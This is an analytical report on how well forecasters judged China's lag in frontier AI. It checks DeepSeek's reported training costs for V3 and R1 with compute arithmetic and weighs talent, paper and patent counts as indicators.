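|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Eric Schmidt | China will lead unless the US spends billions more | Research spending | Too conditional to score |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | "Years, not months"; two or three years | Chinese models and papers, chips, censorship | Level too high by ten months or more |
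| October 2023 | ChinaTalk guest | China will lag for a while | Regulation, founders' motivation | No number; the gap narrowed |
| October 2023 | Eric Schmidt | "A couple years behind", but China will win | Chips, scarce Chinese text | Level too high by about ten months or more |
| January and May 2024 | Clark | DeepSeek is a strong team; Chinese models will matter | DeepSeek's papers | Right on direction and identity; no level |
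| April 2024 | Joe Tsai | "Possibly two years" | Chip controls | Level too high by ten months or more |
| 7 May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | "Two or three years probably" | Chip shortage | Level too high by ten months or more |
| 7 May 2024 | Patel and Nishball | Chinese companies are "now competitive" | V2's paper, prices and scores | Right on direction and identity; no level |
| May 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | "Steps behind" GPT-5 | His own work as a developer | Right, but no number |
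| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng | "One or two years" | Common opinion in China | Lower end plausible, upper end too high |
| August 2024 | ITIF | "Only a matter of time" before China catches up | Test scores, interviews, publications | Right on direction; no date; favoured other companies |
| 18 November 2024 | Eric Schmidt | The US is falling behind | Electricity, subsidies, chips | Wrong in the opposite direction |
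| 20 November 2024 | Forum commenter | Six to 12 months | Release dates | Right on level |
| 22 November 2024 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 24% chance of a top-three model within a year | Forecasters' combined judgement | Happened two months later |

In 2024, the easiest thing to forecast correctly was that the gap between American and Chinese models would narrow. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on Chatbot Arena shrank from 103 points to 23, according to Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*. The points work like chess ratings, so a 103-point lead means users preferred the American model in about 64% of direct comparisons, and a 23-point lead means about 53%.

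But people who noticed the gap narrowing often extrapolated too far. ITIF's report suggested that China might surpass the United States, and its author, Hodan Omaar, said in ITIF's press release that Americans might "soon find" themselves copying China. The report gave no date, so there is no deadline by which its forecast can be proven wrong. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face expected China to start leading in 2025, but it did not.

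Schmidt's opinions changed the most. On 18 November 2024, two days before DeepSeek's preview, he told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind, as The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. Six months earlier he had put China two or three years back. Both statements were wrong, the earlier one because it overstated the American lead and the later one because it understated it. Together they would mean that Chinese developers had covered two and a half to three and a half years of American progress in half a year. He also retracted his earlier estimate on a Bloomberg podcast, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, after seeing new Chinese models that he "never thought would be possible". He named Alibaba's Qwen and another model, but not DeepSeek, so his surprise did not begin with R1.

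### What the high estimates had in common

Chips appear in most of the estimates that put China too far behind. Schmidt said at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson, that he and other experts had known software would leak but had expected limits on hardware to hold China back. He thought the limits did so for a time. This partly supports the view that analysts relied too much on chips. But the guest on ChinaTalk expected a lasting gap without mentioning chips, and Toner and her co-authors gave at least as much space to censorship and dependence on foreign research.

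The shared mistake was more general. Each of these people identified a real burden on Chinese AI companies and assumed that it would hold back the country's best model by a similar amount. However, a country's capability lag depends on its best laboratory, and a typical one can be much further behind. Suppose that a country has ten laboratories whose lags are spread at random between six and 36 months. The average is 21 months, close to what Tsai said. The expected lag of the best one is

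6 + (36 − 6) / (10 + 1) ≈ 9 months.

The Chinese researchers who spoke to Toner and her co-authors could have been right about the laboratories they knew but wrong about China as a whole, as these invented numbers illustrate.

DeepSeek was less exposed to several of the burdens on the list. It could use the chips that High-Flyer had bought. According to ChinaTalk's translation, it was the only one of the seven start-ups that did nothing but research, so it felt less pressure to release consumer products. R1 was also strongest in mathematics and programming, where there is little to censor. These advantages are easier to see in hindsight. An analyst in 2023 would have had to predict that at least one of many laboratories would avoid such burdens, which was more likely than it sounds.

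People who read Chinese technical papers were clearly better at picking out DeepSeek than those who reasoned from chips or politics. Clark, Patel and Nishball all did so from its publications, well before the preview. The record doesn't show that such readers were better at estimating the level of Chinese capabilities, because they rarely gave a number. Toner, Xiao and Ding had also read Chinese papers, and their number was too high. However, their article appeared the month before Liang founded DeepSeek, so part of the later readers' advantage was that there was better work to read in 2024. The most accurate estimate of the level came from someone who compared release dates, which requires no Chinese and very little engineering knowledge.

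This gives some support to the view that R1 was on trend. An informed person could have known in November 2024 that Chinese models usually followed US models within a year, but the heads of large companies kept saying the lag was two years. That estimate was already wrong before R1, and government agencies had not given the public a better one.

### How selection distorts the list

This list favours people whom journalists like to quote. Schmidt has four of the 14 rows because he often speaks in public and readily gives figures. An engineer who privately estimated the gap at between four months and two years would not appear. Confident statements also tend to be more extreme, so the list probably exaggerates how wrong informed opinion was.

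The early praise for DeepSeek has the opposite problem, because people went looking for it after January 2025 and nobody had a reason to look up old praise for Baichuan. Calvello even includes an obscure blog that had called DeepSeek "a game-changer in the AI industry", which someone has written about almost every AI company.

Clark's record is better, but it needs the same caution. The issue of his newsletter that praised V2 also covered a simulated hospital from Tsinghua University and an attack on chatbots from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He tried the attack on Claude, and it failed. He writes about a great deal of Chinese research, so to judge how significant it was that he noticed DeepSeek, one would have to count the other Chinese teams he admired in back issues that went on to achieve little.

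The RAND question is least affected by this, because its rules and the crowd's answer were fixed before anyone knew the result. It also reflects worst on informed forecasters, who could see the preview and still thought a Chinese model was unlikely to rank in the top three.

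## Estimating what a model cost to train

Few forecasts made before 2025 came with a calculation that anyone could check. Training costs are easier to check because a developer who publishes a model and a paper about it gives outsiders most of what they need. From 26 December 2024, a month before the market fell, anyone could have tested the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 in a few minutes. The calculation is only possible after a model is released, so it can't warn that one is coming, but it can correct a wrong first impression.

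### The arithmetic for V3

During training, the chips run each token forwards through the network to make a prediction. This takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter involved. They then work backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Hence the usual rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for a given token) and D is the number of training tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the result is

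6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Someone who forgot that V3 is a mixture of experts and used all 671 billion parameters would get an answer 18 times too high.

The next step is to check whether the chips could have done this much arithmetic in the reported time. DeepSeek's 2.788 million GPU-hours are about 10 billion seconds, so each H800 averaged about 330 trillion operations a second. Utilisation is the ratio of this speed to the chip's peak speed. Measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the company's engineers, imply a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Utilisation was therefore about 33% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI arrived at 23% in early 2025 because it assumed a slower version of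 the H800.

These figures are believable. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for training on H800s. V3 is near the bottom of that range because its experts sit on different chips, and each token's data has to travel to eight experts in each of 58 layers. Epoch AI calculated that one stage of this data transfer would take 11 days over the cluster's main network, and a training run needs several such stages. DeepSeek reduced the delay by moving data while the chips were calculating and by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. Because the chips still lost so much time, Epoch AI was more puzzled by why V3 had cost so much than by why it had cost so little.

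In the later paper, Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which matches the 2.664 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for the main part of the run. They also counted 250 billion operations per token. The rule gives 222 billion, about 11% too low for V3, because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it. Since both papers come from DeepSeek, their agreement shows only that the company's account is consistent.

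At $2 per GPU-hour, 2.788 million GPU-hours cost $5.576 million. An outsider who distrusts the reported hours can do without them:

cost = compute / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Denain and Wu use prices from $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and, for models trained with 8-bit numbers, a peak speed of 1,513 trillion operations a second. On these assumptions, V3 needed between 1.7 and 4.0 million GPU-hours and cost between $2.6 million and $12 million. DeepSeek's cost figure is a little more than twice the low end of that range and a little less than half the high end.

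### Which of the numbers outsiders can verify

Anyone can confirm the size of the model by downloading it. Epoch AI did so from the configuration file, which lists 58 layers with 256 experts each. Every expert consists of three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers, so the experts contain

58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion parameters.

Every token uses the other 17 billion parameters. It also uses only eight of the 256 experts in a layer, which adds about 20 billion, for a total close to the 37 billion that DeepSeek reported.

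The weights don't show how many tokens the model was trained on, how long the run took or whether the chips really used 8-bit numbers, so outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's own account. They also had to rely on it for the type of chip until the fingerprinting method from Unemployment Labs matched V3 to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is what DeepSeek had reported.

The token count matters most, because the estimate rises in proportion to it. The table's third column shows how fast each chip must have run if the reported hours are right. The last column assumes that the chips ran at the speed worked out above and that the reported hours were also wrong.

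| Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Speed per chip, with reported hours | Cost at the original speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 trillion (half) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 164 trillion a second | $2.8 million |
| 14.8 trillion (reported) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 327 trillion a second | $5.6 million |
| 22.2 trillion (half as many again) | 4.9 × 10^24 | 491 trillion a second | $8.4 million |
| 29.6 trillion (double) | 6.6 × 10^24 | 655 trillion a second | $11.2 million |

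Even the highest speed is only a third of the chip's 8-bit peak, so training on twice as many tokens could also have fit within the reported hours.

The reported cost of V3's final training run is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten. For the run to have cost $50 million, DeepSeek would have had to either train V3 on about 130 trillion tokens, four times as many as it reported for its largest model in 2026, or run its chips at less than 2% of their 8-bit peak. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions outside estimates for V3 from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The higher estimates make sense only if they include much more than the final run.

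Opinion in early 2025 was more divided than this arithmetic suggests. In *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, a quick review for the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) noted scepticism about the $5.6 million figure and thought it hard to reach reliable conclusions from outside. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. It gave as one reason for the doubts that V3 performed better than other models trained with similar resources. But that performance is evidence about how good DeepSeek's methods were, and is little help in judging whether it lied about the GPU hours.

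### What the $5.6 million leaves out

As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* makes clear, the $5.6 million covers only V3's own training. Readers who took it for the company's whole budget had overlooked a sentence that had been public for a month. The missing items include:

- Research. To find out whether 8-bit numbers would damage the model, DeepSeek trained test models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens. The larger ones resembled V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, training one such model with 8-bit numbers and one with 16-bit numbers for comparison takes about 8% of V3's training compute, and this settled a single design question. According to Patel and colleagues, another of V3's features, a way of storing less data about earlier text, had taken a team several months to develop.
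- Failed runs. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of V3 and start again from there. It was less lucky later. Insiders quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* described a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, when the company was adapting to different chips.
- Data. Someone has to collect and clean trillions of tokens of text. The 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek listed for V3's post-training are also too few to include training the R1-series model that helped to improve V3's reasoning.
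- Staff. DeepSeek had about 150 employees in January 2025 and allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million, according to Patel and colleagues. One such salary is almost a quarter of V3's reported cost.
- The chips themselves. The $2 is an assumed rental price, but DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres.

Two stock market listings give an idea of how large the first two items can be. MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company released. Final runs made up 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6%, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion.

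If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, V3's $5.6 million implies that research computing cost $25 million to $58 million in total. DeepSeek released other models in the same year, so the true total was probably higher.

A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, since it can read what worked elsewhere or train on a leader's outputs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Zhipu doesn't, and Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to settle the question. If DeepSeek did learn from the leaders in this way, American companies paid for some of the research behind V3.

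### DeepSeek's chips and total spending

Four days after the market fell, Patel and colleagues published the best-known estimate of what DeepSeek owned. They believed the company had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, which it shared with High-Flyer for trading, research, training and serving users. About 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s. The rest would be H20s, of which DeepSeek had many more on order. They estimated capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and operating costs at $944 million. In the same analysis, they were "confident" only that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips. The $1.6 billion figure covers whole servers and may include H20s that had not yet arrived.

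This estimate is hard to evaluate. Patel and colleagues follow the chip supply chain and say that Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in nine months. They also cite job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of thousands of chips. But they sell the detailed breakdown in a commercial product, the Accelerator Model, so most readers cannot check how they assigned particular chips to DeepSeek.

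Alexandr Wang, the founder of the American data company Scale AI, had already made a simpler version of the claim, saying he believed DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues rejected this because the H800 and H20 are different chips from the H100. If 30,000 of the 50,000 chips were H20s, each with 0.15 times the 8-bit performance of an H100, the whole fleet would equal about 24,500 H100s, about half of Wang's figure.

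The H100s are the most contentious part, because American rules barred their sale to China. The Decoder reported that American officials had suspected DeepSeek of having some. Nvidia confirmed that the H800s used for R1 had arrived before the restrictions took effect, but this does not settle whether DeepSeek also had smuggled or rented H100s.

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek reported far fewer chips. They described a network designed to connect up to 16,384, but wrote that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they had deployed just over two thousand. That figure covers one cluster, and Patel and colleagues thought the company's chips were spread over several places. But if DeepSeek had already had 10,000 H800s, it would have had less reason to blame regulations for deploying only two thousand.

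The amount of training is another reason to doubt that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips. At $2 an hour, $25 million to $58 million of research computing is 12 to 29 million GPU-hours, which 1,400 to 3,300 chips could supply in a year. Even three times that total would have needed only about 10,000 chips. The rest may have been used to serve users or trade shares, and DeepSeek may have experimented far more than MiniMax or Zhipu did. But it ran short of capacity when new users arrived in January 2025, so it probably had no large idle reserve. DeepSeek could have had 50,000 chips, but the public evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for V3's training cost.

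The two totals are consistent. Patel and colleagues' figures imply about $32,000 of capital spending per chip, so a newcomer would have had to pay roughly $66 million for the 2,048 chips before training anything. DeepSeek used those chips for less than two months and could then reuse them. With operating costs included, each chip in the estimate costs about $51,000. Spread over four years of constant use, that is $1.45 an hour, so DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour was fair. The mistake in January 2025 was to compare the rental value of one run with the money that American companies were investing in data centres for years of use.

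### The $294,000 for R1

As of January 2025, DeepSeek had not disclosed what it spent on turning V3 into R1. Patel and colleagues thought it was withholding the figure deliberately, because publishing it would reveal that the company had more chips than it let on. On 17 September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, using 512 H800s, in documents accompanying the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper in Nature. CTV News noted that this was the company's first estimate of R1's training cost.

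The sum is easy to reconstruct from the details given in *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!* (2026) and BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover*:

- R1-Zero: 198 hours on 512 chips, or about 101,000 GPU-hours
- R1: 80 hours on 512 chips, or about 41,000 GPU-hours
- Preparing training examples: 5,000 GPU-hours

That makes about 147,000 GPU-hours, which cost $294,000 at $2 each. BestHub reports 648 chips, but that many would have cost about $370,000, so 648 is probably a misprint for 64 × 8 (512).

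R1 therefore took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3. Epoch AI's estimate of $1 million was more than three times too high, partly because it assumed, based on DeepSeek's earlier papers, that the model attempted each question 64 times instead of 16. Correcting this alone lowers the estimate to about $250,000, but the close match may be luck because Epoch AI also guessed the number of questions per step. The original error is reasonable for an estimate made within days of R1's release. It also shows that the cost of reinforcement learning is harder for outsiders to estimate than that of ordinary training, for which they need only two numbers.

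If 512 chips were enough, DeepSeek had little to hide about its chip use in the January paper. The evidence is still DeepSeek's own statement, though this time reviewers could ask questions.

The largest cost the $294,000 figure excludes is that of the base model, V3, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put at about $6 million. The figure also excludes early experiments on smaller models, for which DeepSeek used A100s. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, this was the first time the company had acknowledged owning any A100s. The figure again excludes salaries, failed attempts and the purchase of chips.

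Both TechSpot and CTV News reported the $294,000 alongside a 2023 remark by OpenAI head Sam Altman that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. V3 is DeepSeek's comparable model, so the number to compare with Altman's is about $5.9 million for V3 and R1 together. The gap is still large, but 20 times smaller than the headlines implied.

### The comparison with Llama

Altman gave no details, so a model with published GPU-hours makes a better comparison. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, for 30.84 million hours on H100s. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) compared this with V3's 2.788 million hours, an 11-fold difference, and judged Llama's performance to be comparable or worse. At $2 an hour, Llama's run would have cost about $62 million. The gap is impressive, but it is much smaller than in the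 claim Mercer and colleagues had repeated, that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models.

Most of the gap exists because V3 needs far less arithmetic per token than Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Zhao and colleagues counted 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama and 250 billion for V3, a ratio of 9.8. If the two models trained on about the same number of tokens, this ratio accounts for nearly the whole difference in hours. DeepSeek did not get much more arithmetic out of each chip than Meta did, although it deserves some credit for keeping up on H800s, which have slower connections.

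Sanderson and colleagues warned that the comparison mixes several causes, because the chips and other methods also differed. They preferred an estimate of about sevenfold for the benefit of a mixture of experts alone, from an older experiment in which a dense model and a mixture of experts used the same amount of computation per token.

The result also depends on which Llama model V3 is compared with, since V3's saving in training compute over the smaller Llama 3 70B was only about twofold. An analyst who ranked models by training compute in December 2024 would have put V3 below Llama 3 70B, although V3 was clearly better.

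### What later Chinese models disclose

Outsiders can still do the first step for DeepSeek's newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, and *Kimi K2* (2025) does the same for Moonshot's earlier model. For Kimi K3, anyone can read the size from Moonshot's released files. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters for it, of which 104 billion are active, with 16 of 896 experts handling each token.

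The table applies the same rule to all of them. For K3 it assumes a token count somewhere between K2's and V4-Pro's.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
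| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 15.5–33 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 |

V4-Pro took about three times as much training compute as V3. Converting this into dollars is harder than it was in 2024, because DeepSeek gave V3's GPU-hours in the abstract of its report and a table of costs in the introduction, and V4's abstract and introduction contain neither. If compute had cost the same as it did for V3, Denain and Wu's ranges would give a training cost of $8 million to $36 million.

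Even the type of chip is in dispute. On the day of V4's release, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors, whereas the fingerprint in the weights suggests Nvidia's Blackwell. These chips differ in speed, price and utilisation, so an analyst who assumes the wrong one will get both the hours and the cost wrong.

The compute estimate has also become less complete. DeepSeek described "notable instability challenges" in training V4 and found that going back to an earlier saved version of the model helped only temporarily. Each time DeepSeek went back, the chips repeated work that the 33-trillion-token count may not include.

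Post-training has grown more elaborate too. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. An estimate from the 6 × N × D rule with 33 trillion tokens excludes all of this training. The omission hardly mattered for V3, because post-training took 0.2% of the GPU hours. R1's post-training took about 5% as many GPU hours as all of V3's training, and V4's could have taken much more.

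The estimate for K3 is the least certain, because it changes by 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice V3's total, for every ten trillion training tokens. Kimi (2026) announced the model on 16 July and left the training details to a later technical report. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, that report is 47 pages long and includes material on data, training and design.

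Outsiders nevertheless know more about Chinese models than about the American models they want to use for comparison. Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by how much the developer has disclosed. It rates its estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro as high-precision because it could use the parameter and token counts. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only remarks about the cost, and its estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. K3 could have taken more training compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or a tenth as much.

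## Talent, publications and patents as indicators

Outsiders can estimate a model's training cost only after its release. Its developers start work years earlier and usually publish papers along the way, so many analysts judge a country's AI prospects by counting its researchers, papers and patents. China looked strong on most of these counts well before 2025. But because the counts cover whole countries, they did not single out DeepSeek, the small company whose 2025 releases came as a surprise.

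### The people behind DeepSeek

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, took the names on five papers that DeepSeek published between January 2024 and February 2025. They looked up all 223 people in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and reconstructed each career from the institutions listed on that person's publications. They found affiliations for 201:

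- 111 (55%) had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions.
- 197 (98%) had been at a Chinese institution at some point.
- 49 (24%) had been at an American one, 31 of them for just one year.
- In 2025, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones.

Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train frontier researchers on its own, which export controls cannot prevent. They also disputed the popular view that DeepSeek had succeeded with beginners. The median DeepSeek researcher had 249 citations, and the 31 people who worked on all five papers had a median of 501. The 265 people OpenAI credited on its o1 model had a median of 338.

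These career histories are less certain than the precise numbers make them look. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) explains that researchers are hard to tell apart in catalogues because many share a name and journals spell or abbreviate names differently. OpenAlex probably confused some of DeepSeek's staff with other people, since the American institutions in Zegart and Johnston's study include Pfizer, a cancer centre in Houston, a children's hospital in Boston and a charity for infants. Zegart and Johnston also count Peiyi Wang, who worked on all five papers, among those who moved to the United States and stayed, apparently at Boston College. But DeepSeek's own paper of February 2024 lists Wang as an intern from Peking University.

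If OpenAlex merges two people's records, the combined record lists more institutions and citations than either person has. A one-year American affiliation may come from a single misattributed paper. The true share of DeepSeek's researchers who never left China is therefore probably above 55%, though counting short stays abroad that produced no publication would lower it. The study's claim that the researchers with American experience were the most accomplished is weaker, because merged records would create the same pattern.

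Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025, too late to provide a warning. An analyst could have compiled most of their list of researchers in May 2024, when DeepSeek named 156 people on the V2 paper, but the list would have been little help in predicting how good the next model would be. Citations tend to rise after a success, and in an update covering seven papers and 356 people, the Hoover Institution (2026) found that the median citation count had risen from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's work from 2025. The share of researchers with only Chinese affiliations had barely changed, at 145 of 271.

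DeepSeek's contributor lists are more useful for estimating the company's size. The company credited 105 people with research and engineering on V2 and, seven months later, 148 on V3.

### National talent counts before 2025

The best-known count of AI talent came from MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, which studies US-China relations. MacroPolo sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the top AI conferences, and recorded where they earned their undergraduate degrees and where they worked at the time. Its first sample had 675 people from the 2019 conference, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). NeurIPS accepts about a fifth of the papers it receives, so MacroPolo treated these people as roughly the top 20% of the field.

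Five years before V3, China had already trained 29% of top researchers and the United States 20%, according to figures quoted by Econlib. But most of China's elite researchers then moved to the United States, as MIT Technology Review (2024) recalled when MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* came out. In that second edition, China's share had risen to almost half and the American share was about 18%, according to The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*. The tracker still found that more top researchers worked in the United States than in any other country, and that the United States had 60% of the leading institutions. The Paulson Institute stressed in its press release that more researchers were staying in their home countries.

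A Chinese laboratory can most easily hire people who are already in China. Their share of the world's top researchers is roughly

share trained in China × share of those who stay.

City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70% of researchers with Chinese first degrees were still in China in 2025, more than double the proportion in 2019. The 2019 figure must have been below 35%, so researchers who trained and stayed in China made up at most 10% of MacroPolo's first sample. If China still trained about half of the top researchers in 2025, those who stayed would make up about a third of all top researchers. This estimate is only approximate because it combines separate counts. Still, the share available to Chinese laboratories would have more than tripled while the share trained in China less than doubled. An analyst who looked only at where researchers took their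 degrees would have missed much of the change.

A reader of the tracker in March 2024 could have concluded that China had enough talented people for a frontier laboratory, but not which laboratory it would be or when it would emerge. In the same article, The New York Times assumed that China lagged in the technology behind ChatGPT.

Suppose an analyst had taken China's lead in training researchers as a sign that a Chinese model would come close to the frontier within a year, and had repeated this warning every New Year's Day from 2020. The first four warnings would have been wrong, and the fifth would have come true only when DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024.

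Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the United States as home to more AI talent than any other country, but the data behind that claim exclude people in China. City AM, citing the research company Digital Science, reports that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined.

### Papers and patents

Stanford HAI's counts of papers and patents do include China. The figures below are for 2024 unless the table gives another year.

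| Measure | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | English-language AI papers in OpenAlex, by the country of the researchers' institutions | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations | References to AI papers | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Top 100 papers | The year's most-cited papers, credited to every country involved | 41 | 46 |
| Patents | AI patents granted worldwide | 74.2% | 12.1% |
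| Patent citations, 2010–24 | References in later patents to earlier AI patents | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable models, 2025 | Models that Epoch AI judged important | 30 | 50 |

The publication shares are too low for both countries, because OpenAlex had no country for 39.3% of the papers. Among the papers with a known country, China's share is about 29% and the American share 12%.

China's lead over the United States in AI papers and patents shrinks or disappears when the measure is more selective. China publishes more than twice as many papers but has slightly fewer of the most-cited ones. It receives six times as many patents, but 44% of Chinese AI patents have no citations after ten years, compared with 19% of American ones. Patent citations are only a rough guide to quality, because inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country. AI patents also cover a wide range of inventions,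 many of which may have little to do with frontier models. Stanford HAI's examples include a method for dividing computing power among online services and a system for mapping natural hazards, and neither would help predict the development of a reasoning model.

A country can publish many AI papers without producing a frontier model. India produced 7.6% of AI papers in 2024, slightly more than the United States, but it is not among the seven places that Stanford HAI lists as sources of notable models in 2025.

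The count of top papers should be a better indicator, but it hardly changed before V3. China had 33 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021, 34 in both 2022 and 2023, and 41 in 2024. The 2024 figure came out in Stanford's AI Index in April 2026, fifteen months after R1, because papers take time to collect citations and databases take time to record them. By then, the same report put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

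### What DeepSeek's papers gave away in 2024

An analyst would have learned far more from reading DeepSeek's papers than from counting them, because the company published most of the important parts of V3 and R1 separately, months before combining them.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek later used to train R1. The usual method until then, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, called a critic, alongside the model to estimate how well an attempt should do. The critic is typically as large as the model itself. GRPO replaces the critic's estimate with the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem, so training needs much less memory and computing power.

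Shao and colleagues tried GRPO on a small model with 7 billion parameters, which they had first trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text selected from a public archive of web pages. GRPO raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, close to the scores of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. It also raised the model's score from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese test that was not used in the reinforcement learning. Three of the paper's four core contributors were interns from Tsinghua and Peking universities, and such people are easily left out of a count of established researchers.

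The network design followed in May with V2, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters that used 21 billion per token. According to the V2 paper's abstract, the model cost 42.5% less to train than DeepSeek's previous large model and needed 93.3% less memory to keep track of earlier text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that V2 had "thoroughly validated" both main elements of V3's design and had already used GRPO. V3's method of spreading work evenly among the experts came from another 2024 paper.

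With the V2 paper and knowledge of High-Flyer's chips, an analyst could have made a real forecast in May 2024. V2 had trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so by the 6 × N × D rule it took

6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 A100s. Running at 30% of peak speed for two months, 10,000 of them could perform about 4.9 × 10^24 operations, almost five times as many as DeepSeek-V2 had needed and about 50% more than V3 would need. The company could therefore train a much larger model of the same design as V2 without buying more chips. An analyst who forecast this would have had to assume that High-Flyer could connect all those chips and spare them from trading, and would have been wrong about the chip type, since DeepSeek used H800s. But the analyst would have identified the right company and come close to the right scale.

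R1 was harder to foresee. In February 2024, GRPO had added about five percentage points to a small model's score, whereas R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME later rose by 62 points. DeepSeek's earlier reinforcement learning had depended on worked examples that were slow to collect. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, identifies trying to do without these examples as the new idea behind R1-Zero. DeepSeek did not describe this approach until January 2025.

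OpenAI provided the remaining evidence in September 2024 when it released o1-preview, which showed how much a language model could gain from reinforcement learning. A technical reader then knew, two months before DeepSeek's own preview, that the approach worked and that DeepSeek had a strong base model and a version of the approach that needed less compute. That reader could reasonably have expected DeepSeek to make an attempt, but could not have been sure that it would succeed.

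These papers look more conspicuous in hindsight than they were at the time. Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, or some 700 a day, and many described promising methods that led nowhere. Even Zegart and Johnston, writing after R1, treated the five papers they studied as DeepSeek's complete published research and left out *DeepSeekMath*.

### Making these indicators more useful

Analysts could read fewer papers by starting with the laboratories. In July 2024 China had only seven start-ups building large models, plus a few big technology companies, and a small team could have read every technical paper they published. For each laboratory, the team could have recorded the methods, the size of the models, the number of researchers, any known chips and what it expected next. After a year the team would have known how often a promising paper led to a strong model, which nobody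 can work out from DeepSeek alone.

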